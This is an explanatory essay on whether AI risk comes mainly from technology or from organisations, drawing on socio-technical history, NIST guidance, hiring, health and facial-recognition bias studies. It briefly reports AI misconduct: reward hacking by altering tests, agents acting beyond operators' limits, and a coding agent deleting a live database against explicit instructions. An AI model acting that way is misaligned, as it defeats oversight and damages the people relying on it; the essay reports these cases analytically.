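# Is AI risk mainly technical or organisational? The socio-technical view of AI governance and the reply from technical safety

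## What does it mean to call an AI system socio-technical?

A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that shape its effects. Researchers and regulators who apply the term to artificial intelligence (AI) mean that nobody can tell how dangerous an AI system is by examining its software alone. Some of them also argue that the risks of AI come mainly from organisations, so governing AI mainly means governing the companies and public bodies that build and use it. Many researchers in technical AI safety, who study how models learn and fail, do not accept that second claim.

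An automated hiring screen illustrates the idea. Suppose two employers license the same language model to score job applications. At the first, a recruiter reads every application and uses the scores only to decide what order to read them in. The second rejects every application below a cut-off without anyone reading it. Suppose the model also has the bias reported in Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, which found that language models consistently favoured résumés they had generated themselves, even when the quality of the content was equal. The bias against human-written résumés ranged from 67% to 82%, depending on the model. At the first employer, this bias changes the order in which the recruiter reads the applications. At the second, the same model with the same bias denies some people interviews because they wrote their own résumés.

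Automated screening does not necessarily do harm. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which employers picked some finalists with the help of AI-run interviews and others from résumés. The first group passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often.

The company that builds a model is its developer, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer. One organisation may be both. The deployment context is the setting in which the model is used, including who relies on the output and for what decision. The second employer has also settled, perhaps without discussion, on an acceptable error, which is the rate and kind of mistakes it will tolerate and who bears them, in this case the applicants.

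### The coal mines

The term "socio-technical" comes from studies of British coal mining that the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, began in 1949. Trist, one of the researchers, later wrote their history in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). The government had nationalised the industry and was mechanising it, but productivity did not rise in step with the machinery. Absence averaged 20%, and men were leaving for the factories. The new equipment had come in with "longwall" working, in which a large crew works a long face of coal in a fixed cycle of shifts. Management gave each man a single task and relied on supervisors to coordinate the cycle.

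Ken Bamforth, a trainee at the Institute who had been a miner himself, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found a seam where small groups swapped jobs and shifts among themselves with very little supervision. They had few accidents, low absence and high output. A manager had devised the technical layout, and the miners, with their union's support, had proposed how to staff it, borrowing from the way small teams worked before the machines arrived. Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper is the usual starting point for the socio-technical approach, but it is about the conventional longwall, because the regional coal board had objected to any mention of the seam that worked better. Trist concluded that an organisation's results depend on the fit between its people and its equipment, and that designing the two separately was a mistake.

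Trist, Higgin and colleagues measured this in later work from the same programme. *Alternative Work Organizations* compares two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own pay arrangement. On the other, 41 men shared one pay note equally and rotated through the tasks. A quarter of working time on the conventional face went on extra work that one group created for another. Cuttermen, for instance, were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving coal for the next shift to dig out.

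| | Conventional face | Self-organised face |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Weeks before the face first lost a cut | 12 | 65 (none lost) |

The output figures already allow for the conventional face's poorer haulage. The design is an early counterfactual test. It changes one factor and holds the rest as fixed as possible to see whether the harm still occurs. Trist and colleagues warned that a single pair of faces could establish the direction of the effect but not its size. More important for the argument about AI, the comparison shows that organisation made a large difference, but not that it mattered more than machinery, because only the organisation varied. Showing that would take a second comparison, with the machinery changed and the organisation fixed. Engineering also played a part in the South Yorkshire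 seam, where only better roof control had made the shorter faces workable.

### The term in AI policy

Seventy years later, the word is common in AI policy. Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a 2024 explainer for the research institute Data & Society, defines the socio-technical perspective as viewing society and technology as one coherent system. (In its version of the mining story the client is a private mine owner, whereas Trist remembered a nationalised industry.) The explainer presents socio-technical analysis as a complement to technical analysis. It adds questions about what happens once people use the system or are affected by it, but engineers still have to ask whether the code works and meets its specification.

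Their best illustration is Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning tool that helps staff at Duke University Hospital spot sepsis, which is often deadly and hard to diagnose. The designers had modelled physicians' expertise, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of running the tool and interpreting its output. The tool was effective partly because those staff rebuilt their routines around it. Testing the algorithm on stored patient records would not have revealed their work or the changes to their routines.

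The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word more loosely. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations, calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical" because societal dynamics and human behaviour influence them. It says risks can emerge from a system's technical features combined with how people use it, who operates it and the social context around it. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how severe its consequences would be. The second employer in the hiring example raises both the likelihood and the severity of harm without changing the model. NIST does not set a tolerable level of risk, leaving that to each organisation and applicable law.

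"Influence" is much weaker than "one coherent system", and Chen and Metcalf object to this kind of loose usage, calling the common gloss, "the interaction between technology and society", accurate but banal. The same vagueness appears in research on "sociotechnical alignment", meaning work on making AI behaviour socially desirable. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 such papers in language technology, labelled each by the behaviour it aimed for, and used the label "underspecified" most often.

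Safety engineers have a stricter tradition to draw on. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) points out that they have long used socio-technical methods. Systems safety, for example, is an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its management, rather than of its parts.

### How a model gets its behaviour

Whether organisations are the main source of risk depends partly on how much of a model's behaviour anyone decides. In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, but a modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, set by a training procedure, that turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, describes the stages, which are roughly as follows.

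1. Developers collect data, much of it from the internet, and filter it to remove duplicates and harmful material. People choose what goes in and what stays out.
2. In pre-training, the developer sets a target, which is the quantity the system is built to predict or maximise. For a language model the target is usually the next fragment of text. The procedure adjusts the numbers a little after each batch of examples so that the right fragment becomes more probable, and it repeats this for weeks or months. Along the way the model picks up grammar, facts, styles of argument and a great deal that nobody listed in advance.
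3. In post-training, developers refine the model with feedback. They may show it worked examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, such as a human rater's approval or a correct answer in mathematics. Approval is a proxy: a measurable stand-in for something, helpfulness perhaps, that no one can measure directly. People choose the proxy. The model learns whatever raises the score.
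4. Developers then build the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Here they add safeguards, meaning filters, monitoring and access limits around the model, as distinct from the model's own learned behaviour.
5. Someone deploys the system, watches how it performs and updates it.

Any single safeguard can fail, so developers now combine several across training, deployment and later monitoring. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

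People make decisions at all five stages, but in the second and third they also start a process whose results they discover only by testing. The self-preference that Xu and colleagues measured looks like one of these results, since it is hard to imagine an engineer asking for it. Still, a developer could have tested for it before release, and an employer could have asked whether anyone had.

Two kinds of cause can therefore contribute to harm from an AI system. A technical cause is a feature of a model or its software, including behaviour learned in training. An organisational cause is a decision, incentive, procedure or lapse in an organisation that builds, tests, sells or uses the system. In the hiring case, the learned bias towards machine-written résumés is a technical cause, and the policy of rejecting people unread is an organisational one. Both were necessary for the harm. This is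 normally the case, which is why it is hard to settle whether AI risk is mainly technical or organisational.

Two technical terms recur in the debate. Misalignment means that a model's behaviour or aims depart from what its developer or user intended. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training or testing by a route the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing a set of tests might alter the tests. Technical causes of harm also include ordinary faults, such as a bug in a filter. A model can also do damage without being misaligned. If a prejudiced employer wants a hiring screen that reproduces its prejudices and gets one, the model has done what its user intended. Wa Nkongolo (2026) argues in *Pluralism in AI Governance* that a system may faithfully carry out its operators' intentions and still deepen inequality or weaken democratic norms.

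### Three levels of organisation

"The organisation" is too coarse a label, because decisions are made in different places. Trist had already distinguished the work group, the whole organisation and the wider society. For AI, the useful division is between the developer, the deployer, and the market and state around them.

Developers choose the data, targets, tests and release dates. Some harms that arise during development cannot be seen in the model's behaviour. Chen and Metcalf describe how OpenAI, wanting a tool to recognise toxic language, hired an outsourcing firm whose poorly paid workers in Kenya had to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. This work made the product safer for its users but harmed the workers.

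Deployers decide how an AI system is used, often without knowing enough about it. According to NIST, a developer frequently has no information about how customers will use its system, while a deployer may not notice that its particular use carries risks the developer never considered. Both can therefore act sensibly on what they know and still leave some risks unaddressed.

Markets and governments shape both. In 2016 the US Congress required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to log their visits in an app that tracks their location. Lawmakers wanted to minimise the burden but gave the states little guidance, and Chen and Metcalf report that the result was intrusive software that fitted the job badly. Better management at a single care agency could not have undone the mandate. NIST similarly admits that its own framework cannot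 by itself give organisations the incentives to take risk seriously.

### A weak claim and a strong one

People who call AI socio-technical may be making either of two claims. The weak claim is that human choices shape every AI system. The strong claim is that organisations are the main source of AI risk and the main place to act on it.

Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim. The OECD describes the NIST framework as treating AI as a socio-technical system, without presenting this as contentious. *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the American Bankers Association and other business groups urged the US government to keep the framework's core structure. They praised it for being voluntary and flexible, so their letter is better evidence that they don't object to the socio-technical idea than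 that they have adopted Trist's theory. The government has ordered a revision, but the order, as NIST describes it, targets references to misinformation, diversity and climate change and does not mention the socio-technical definition. However, the weak claim is equally true of bridges and aspirin, and it does not help a regulator decide where to look first.

The strong version of the socio-technical view, that the main danger lies outside the model, is disputed. An article on the World Economic Forum's site in February 2026 leaned towards it by presenting the socio-technical view as the cure for a "myth" that AI is only mathematics or code. Wa Nkongolo also comes close, arguing that technical correctness is not enough when the institution deploying a model is at odds with public values. But technical failures could still be the larger danger even if technical correctness is not enough, and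 much writing on the subject moves from the weaker claim to the stronger one. *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, by Chen and Metcalf, is more exact about where the stronger view applies. It supports banning AI from decisions on public benefits and from the criminal legal system "regardless of technical accuracy", which makes sense only if improving the model would leave the main danger in those sectors untouched.

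Technical safety researchers reply that some failures arise from how models learn and would remain in a well-run organisation. Official guidance has begun to allow for failures that start in the model. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices concern AI agents that undermine their operators' limits by taking actions no one instructed. AI agents are systems that pursue a task through many steps with tools such as a web browser. A related road map responds to the same concern, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that a technically secure system can still cause harm through unintended actions.

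Yet the recommended responses are actions for organisations: watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming containment before work resumes, and telling the government. One half of the strong claim can therefore be true without the other. A danger may begin in what a model has learned, while the people who run the test have the most practical means of limiting it, at least for now.

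## What does the World Economic Forum article argue, and does the argument hold?

The World Economic Forum article is a short opinion piece by Niusha Shafiabady, professor of computational intelligence at the Australian Catholic University. The Forum prints a notice beneath it that the views are the author's alone. Shafiabady (2026), in *8 myths that are sabotaging modern AI governance*, complains that policy debates treat AI either as a future threat to human existence or as a neutral tool. Both pictures, on this account, distract regulators from software that already influences hiring, workplace monitoring, credit, eligibility for benefits and public administration. The eight myths, with the article's replies, are:

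1. AI is just mathematics or code. (Human choices shape it.)
2. Bigger datasets automatically produce better AI. (Careful, representative data often beat a larger, messier collection.)
3. AI is either neutral or inevitably biased. (Organisations can reduce bias, sometimes almost to nothing.)
4. AI replaces expert judgement. (It can flag and rank, but people stay responsible.)
5. AI is only predictive. (It also ranks, optimises and generates.)
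6. AI systems are unexplainable black boxes. (Opacity is often a choice.)
7. AI is inherently unsafe. (Safety comes from standards, testing, monitoring and oversight.)
8. AI is a future problem. (It already affects who gets hired or dismissed.)

Shafiabady wants policy-makers to establish clear accountability for deployment decisions, set standards for data quality and validation, require explainability and auditing, and give people ways to get redress. Engineers would have to do much of the work these measures require.

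### The case against "just mathematics or code"

The argument about the first myth has roughly this form:

- **Premise 1.** People choose an AI system's data, its target, its deployment context and the errors they will accept.
- **Premise 2.** In job screening, performance scoring and administrative triage, the risk rarely lies in the algorithm alone. It lies in institutional decisions about how to design, deploy and rely on the system.
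- **Premise 3.** A purely technical description leaves those decisions out.
- **Conclusion.** Such a description therefore lets organisations disown responsibility.

The first premise is the weak socio-technical claim. The step from the third premise to the conclusion needs a further assumption, because someone can still be to blame for a technical fault. A bridge builder, for example, cannot escape blame by pointing out that the steel failed. The conclusion follows only if people treat software faults differently, as events outside the organisation's responsibility.

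In UNSW's *When machines decide, who is responsible?* (2025), Yan explains that employees can excuse unethical conduct by saying "the AI suggested it", and that this is easier when nobody knows whether the person, the employer or the developer is accountable. Yan does not measure how often this happens. Shafiabady makes a similar point about redundancies in The Interpreter's *AI didn't fire you. The board did*, arguing that executives choose layoffs, whatever they say about algorithms. The World Economic Forum article's conclusion is therefore plausible, but it concerns blame and does not establish whether the danger starts with the technology or the organisation.

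### What happens when "alone" drops out

The second premise cannot support the much larger claim the article makes near its end, that AI governance failures are "rarely caused by technological limits" and stem from conceptual errors that misdirect regulation.

In a hypothetical set of 100 harmful decisions made with hiring software, 90 needed both a biased model and a careless employer, five came from the model alone, and five came from the employer alone. The premise that the risk is "rarely in the algorithm alone" is true of these cases, yet a technical cause contributed to 95 of them. It is equally true that the risk rarely lies in the institution alone. The premise could hold even if every case had a technical cause, as long as nearly all of them also had an organisational one. It therefore doesn't support the article's next sentence, which states without qualification that the risk lies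 in institutional decisions.

On a more generous reading, a technological limit is a point at which nobody knows how to do better, which is narrower than a technical cause. If known tests would have exposed all those biased models, and known methods would have corrected them, no limit was involved and the employers and developers failed to do the work. "Governance failure" may also mean a regulator's failure to act, rather than the harm itself. On this reading the 95 cases don't refute the claim, but it becomes an empirical claim about what existing methods could have caught, and the article gives no data or cases to support it.

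### What incident records can add

Data that others have collected seem at first to support Shafiabady. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) classified the causes of 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024, allowing several causes per incident.

| Cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Organisational | 58% |
| Human (misuse, over-trust and similar) | 34% |
| Technical | 12% |
| Developers' design decisions | 5% |
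| Governmental | 4% |

This ranking depends heavily on the choice of incidents. The most prominent organisational cause was companies' failure to tell people how their data would be used or to get their consent, which no improvement to a model would fix. A sample of software malfunctions would produce a different ranking. The coding also shows how much the causes overlap. In one case, a facial recognition system wrongly matched a woman to a banned shoplifter, and staff asked her to leave even after she had produced three forms of photo identification. The study rightly cites this both as a technical malfunction and as an instance of people trusting AI too much.

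The figures also do not support the other half of the claim, that governance fails through conceptual error. The organisational causes include breaking the law and knowingly selling unsafe or unethical products, and a company can do either without misunderstanding what AI is.

Broader incident counts do not settle the question. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident overview* uses a language model to classify reports from the public AI Incident Database, and tags about half of them as intentional harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. This could mean that AI systems malfunction less, but it could equally mean that deepfakes have multiplied faster than malfunctions, since incidents involving video, voice and image generators have grown to around half of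 the total. The classifications are also uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers disagreed on some of the labels for the same ten reports.

A deeper problem with using public reports for this purpose is that they can leave out an incident's causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders usually cannot tell whether, for example, a developer's instructions to its human raters led to biased feedback in training. Developers have little incentive to share such findings. A press report would record only that the model was biased and omit the organisational cause behind the technical one. Reports can also omit technical causes, as when a company announces a "process failure" without explaining further.

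The best single case for Shafiabady's position is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used an automated calculation to claim money back from welfare recipients. The government later agreed to repay more than A$751 million to people it had wrongly pursued. *Anti-corruption (and mismanagement) in the age of AI and algocracy* notes that the algorithm was not AI. The method mainly spread a person's annual income evenly across the year, which anyone could have understood. Better models would not have helped much, because an institution can do enormous damage with simple arithmetic. But one such case shows only that organisational failure can be enough to cause harm, not how often technical limits matter elsewhere.

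### Is opacity a choice?

The sixth myth is easier to test, because researchers have compared models that people can read with models they cannot. Shafiabady is largely right about data in a spreadsheet, such as loan applications with columns for income and years in the current job.

A generalised additive model is a good example. It calculates a score as

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

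where β₀ is a starting value and each x is one column of the spreadsheet. Training fits each function to past data. Since each function depends on a single column, a lender can draw it as a curve and read off how many points an applicant lost for a short job history. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes a modern version, the explainable boosting machine, as competitive in accuracy on such data while remaining fully interpretable. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite earlier work as strong evidence against the usual assumption that readable models must be less accurate.

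Choosing an interpretable model has drawbacks. Billa and colleagues tried sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. On yes-or-no problems, the kind a lender or recruiter faces, no method was reliably best, and they could not predict the best one from a dataset's measurable features, so an organisation would have to try several. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mostly on complicated combinations of columns. Large collections of decision trees do better in those cases and generally beat deep neural networks on spreadsheet data, but they are harder to read. A bank that scores loans with a deep network may therefore be giving up readability without gaining accuracy.

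Shafiabady lists interpretable models, explainability techniques and documentation standards together, as if any of them would do, but each would give a rejected applicant something different. An interpretable model, such as an additive one, shows the actual calculation. Documentation describes how someone built and tested the system, and may not mention the applicant's case. Explainability techniques such as SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the credit for a prediction, are used to explain an opaque model after training. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) warns that such explanations may be unfaithful to the model's real reasoning, and says that models readable by design are often preferable for high-stakes decisions.

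Large language models, by contrast, have no short list of inputs with a curve for each, though researchers can explain some of what happens inside them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traces how one model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which suggests that asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for looking inside. Their tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is progress on explaining particular answers, but it is a long way from an account of everything a model might do.

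Opacity can still be the deployer's choice. An employer who screens applications with a language model could use a readable scoring form instead and accept any loss of accuracy. A company that wants an AI agent to write software has no such alternative, because no additive model can write software.

Someone can take the social setting seriously and still think these limits are fundamental. Wanger's *We need to move beyond the idea that AI is the solution* reports a talk that the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave at a Forum meeting in October 2023. Russell wanted developers to ask whether triage software makes an emergency room better or worse, not just whether it is good at triage. In the same talk, he warned that companies would be unable to control their most powerful systems "because we don't even understand how they work".

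### Does safety come from oversight?

Shafiabady answers the seventh myth by saying that AI systems are neither safe nor unsafe in themselves, and that safety "emerges from standards, testing, monitoring and oversight". This is a reasonable reply to people who would ban everything, but it leaves the model out of its account of safety. A test makes a system safer only if it can detect the fault and somebody can then fix it or keep the system out of use. Both conditions depend partly on technology. Even systems safety, which pays close attention to management, counts the model as part of the system.

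The practices on Shafiabady's list are also immature. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain that pre-release tests look for anticipated failures, while real use may produce others through emergent behaviour, attacks or unexpected uses. Monitoring misses incidents too. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which mature high-risk industries collect routinely.

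Some of this supports Shafiabady's argument. An organisation can set up a near-miss register without a scientific breakthrough, so the lack of a register is an organisational failure. Unanticipated behaviour is harder to fit into the argument, because an organisation can run every test it knows and still lack one that would detect the behaviour.

### From scores to agents

All of Shafiabady's examples come from settings in which software produces a score, a ranking or a flag and an institution relies on it. General-purpose agents often act directly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events, nearly all involving such agents or other generative and autonomous systems. The system itself acted in 380 of them, and a person acted on its output in only 36. The registry excludes conventional classifiers that make eligibility or ranking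 decisions, which are the article's main subject, so neither body of evidence can substitute for the other.

One of their records concerns a coding agent on Replit, a software development platform. In July 2025 it reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The case fits the second premise, since someone had given the agent access to the live database. Kumar and colleagues themselves call agent failures "system failures", in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and delegated authority. The case fits the closing claim less well, because tighter permissions would have limited the damage but would not have made the agent follow its instructions.

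The registry contains 92 safety failures like this one, in which no attacker played a part, and 87 of them did real harm. It cannot show how common such failures are, because it is a selection of public disclosures and doesn't count the agents that worked properly. It also cannot prove the value of oversight. Among generative systems that acted, real harm appears in 8% of the records where a person had to approve actions and 54% of those where the system was fully autonomous, but the approval group contains only two records from attacks in the field or safety failures. The rest are disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations, which seldom have a victim.

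Agents were already in use when Shafiabady advised policy-makers to spend less time on speculative futures, since the Replit deletion had happened seven months before the article. The advice about who should answer for deployment and the demand for redress both apply easily to agents. The requirement to explain the system's behaviour does not. A company can meet it for loan scoring by choosing a model that people can read, but there may be no such model to choose for an agent.

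## How do choices about data, targets, context and error produce harm?

The four choices in Shafiabady's argument are data, target, deployment context and acceptable error. Outsiders have measured the damage each can do, mostly in types of scoring software that predate today's language models. Much of the best evidence concerns facial recognition, because government laboratories in the US and the UK test it and publish error rates for different groups of people.

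### Data: the faces that were missing

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all sold software that predicted a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the three products on 1,270 faces. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. In one that the US government had released as geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist graded each face on a six-point scale of skin type.

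Overall, the products were right about 88% to 94% of the time. The errors looked very different once the researchers split them by group.

| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A model can perform badly on faces that are rare in its training photographs, because training adjusts it to reduce its total mistakes across all of them. A group with few photographs adds little to that total, so the model can score well overall while making many mistakes on that group. A test that also includes few people from the group hides the problem. If darker-skinned women make up 4.4% of the test, an error rate of 35% among them adds only about 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

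It is less certain than people often assume that this happened in 2017, because none of the companies had disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the errors but had to infer the cause. They checked one rival explanation, that the African parliaments had published poorer photographs. The pattern also held for the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistent and included both lighter and darker faces. On those portraits, Microsoft's product misclassified only darker women. But skin tone alone can't explain the errors, since Face++ did better on darker men than on lighter women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting gender, that the training photographs lacked.

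*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) reported that all three companies named in the original audit released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not tested, still had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. This suggests that public embarrassment prompted the improvements, but there are no earlier audit results for Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving too. Either way, the three named companies could have closed much of the gap before selling the products.

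Researchers are still finding the same imbalance in the data. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic classifier to estimate skin tones in widely used face datasets, and found that the darker half of a ten-point scale had no significant presence in any of them, including those built to test fairness. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) found that about 2% of the faces in a popular dataset of facial expressions had dark skin. The share of expressions that the model they tested identified correctly differed by up to 11 percentage points between groups.

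Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, and recognition can fail in two ways. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. A false positive matches photographs of two different people. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, poor lighting and badly aimed cameras cause many false negatives, while false positives vary between groups even when the photographs are good. Under-representation in the training data can cause that variation, though NIST attributes false positives mainly to faces that are anatomically alike. In its 2019 tests (extract on Explore AI Ethics, 2019), NIST found much larger gaps between groups in false positives than in false negatives. Many algorithms had these false-positive gaps but some did not, so a buyer could have chosen a product without a large gap.

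### Target: cost in place of illness

Health systems in the US use software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product. According to slides about the study on the website of the insurer SCAN Health Plan, the product reached 70 million patients a year. The software gave each patient a risk score, using the patient's future health costs as the prediction target.

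The researchers started from the principle that two patients with the same score should be equally ill. They compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score, using measures such as the number of active chronic conditions, and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker.

The software accurately predicted patients' costs, which was the task its developers had set. But because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients who were just as ill. For example, of two people with equally severe diabetes and heart disease, one might see specialists regularly and cost $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $8,000. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, an accurate model will admit the first person and leave out the second, and a more accurate model will do so more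 reliably.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those who received extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimated that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%, though no hospital had yet enrolled patients that way. The estimate indicates how much the choice of target mattered. With the same patient records and learning method, a model trained to predict illness could produce a very different list of people to help.

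The new target would need some care too. A count of diagnosed conditions is itself a proxy, and people who rarely see a doctor collect fewer diagnoses. It would probably still be much closer to need than cost is, because it doesn't also penalise patients for receiving less treatment after the diagnosis. (Proxies can fail in another way when a system optimises them very hard, which is a separate problem.)

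*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but failed to see that their proxy concealed it. The paper uses the case to argue that good scores on model tests are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety by themselves. This model would have passed a test against actual costs. To notice the problem, somebody had to ask whether cost was the right thing to test against, and then look at the patients' health.

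### Context: from the laboratory to the street

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Essex Police, a force in the east of England, used a product from the Israeli company Corsight. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives results from two tests of it at a threshold of 55. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used stored images and found that the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist. University of Cambridge researchers used paid actors to test the force's own system, and it recognised 50.7%.

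Grother (2026), in the NIST presentation *Face Recognition*, offers a likely explanation. Face recognition works within what engineers call a capture envelope, a set of limits on head angle, lighting, blur, resolution and anything covering the face. People walking down a street often fall outside these limits. The laboratory figure could therefore be sound and still be a poor guide to how many wanted people Essex Police's cameras would miss.

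The force also made a more basic mistake when it said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above so that false alerts would fall equally on different groups. That figure came from tests of a product made by NEC, which other forces use. Similarity scores from different algorithms have no common scale, as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) points out, so a safe setting for one product may not be safe for another. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the force's equality assessment relied entirely on tests of other companies' software. Corsight's product did not require the force to rely on those tests. Essex Police last used the system in August 2025 and then paused it, citing possible accuracy and bias risks.

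The two tests also differ on fairness. In the Cambridge study, the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. The National Physical Laboratory found the highest recognition rate among Black men and the lowest among white men, but the difference was not statistically significant. If a system recognises Black people more accurately, a wanted Black person on a police watchlist is more likely to be caught than a wanted white person, which is how Matt Bland, a criminologist on the Cambridge study, described the concern.

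The context of a face recognition system includes the people it scans and the people who act on its results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the use of face recognition in stores run by the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Staff confronted customers because of incorrect matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, citing inadequate safeguards before deployment and higher false-positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

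British police have a stricter rule for searches of stored photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) explains that a match is only intelligence. A trained operator and an investigator must both compare the faces, and the investigator must look for other evidence before acting. This makes a false match fairly harmless, but only if the officer who receives it knows the rule. An inspection described in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* found that investigators did not always follow the rule. Roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal standard for evidence of identification, which it does not. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement by the inspectorate, HMICFRS, says that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate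 a match.

Hiring software raises the same difficulty. Xu and colleagues measured self-preference in 2025, but the harm it causes depends on how recruiters use the scores.

### Acceptable error: where to put the threshold

UK police forces can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm with photographs of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 images. In some searches the person was in the reference set, so the software should have found them. In others the person was absent, so any match above the threshold was false.

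| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found, Asian | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Right person found, Black | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
| Right person found, white | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| False match, Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| False match, Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| False match, white | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the software finds people in all three groups about equally well, but its false matches fall almost entirely on Asian and Black people. The false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90 the false matches disappear, but the software becomes noticeably worse at finding Black people who are in the database. A false match puts at risk the person whose custody photograph the search wrongly returns, not the unknown person in the submitted photograph, though the two are usually from the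 same group.

A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise in this table. Police may need a different threshold for a blurred picture from a doorbell camera, because the scores shift with image quality and the volunteers' photographs were generally clear.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and within weeks the council lowered the threshold again. The council and the Home Office have refused to say what it is now.

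The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have identified the wrong people. The police accepted a bias they had measured, but the inspectors who examined the system in 2026 found that forces generally couldn't show how much the technology had improved their performance. The inspectors also couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

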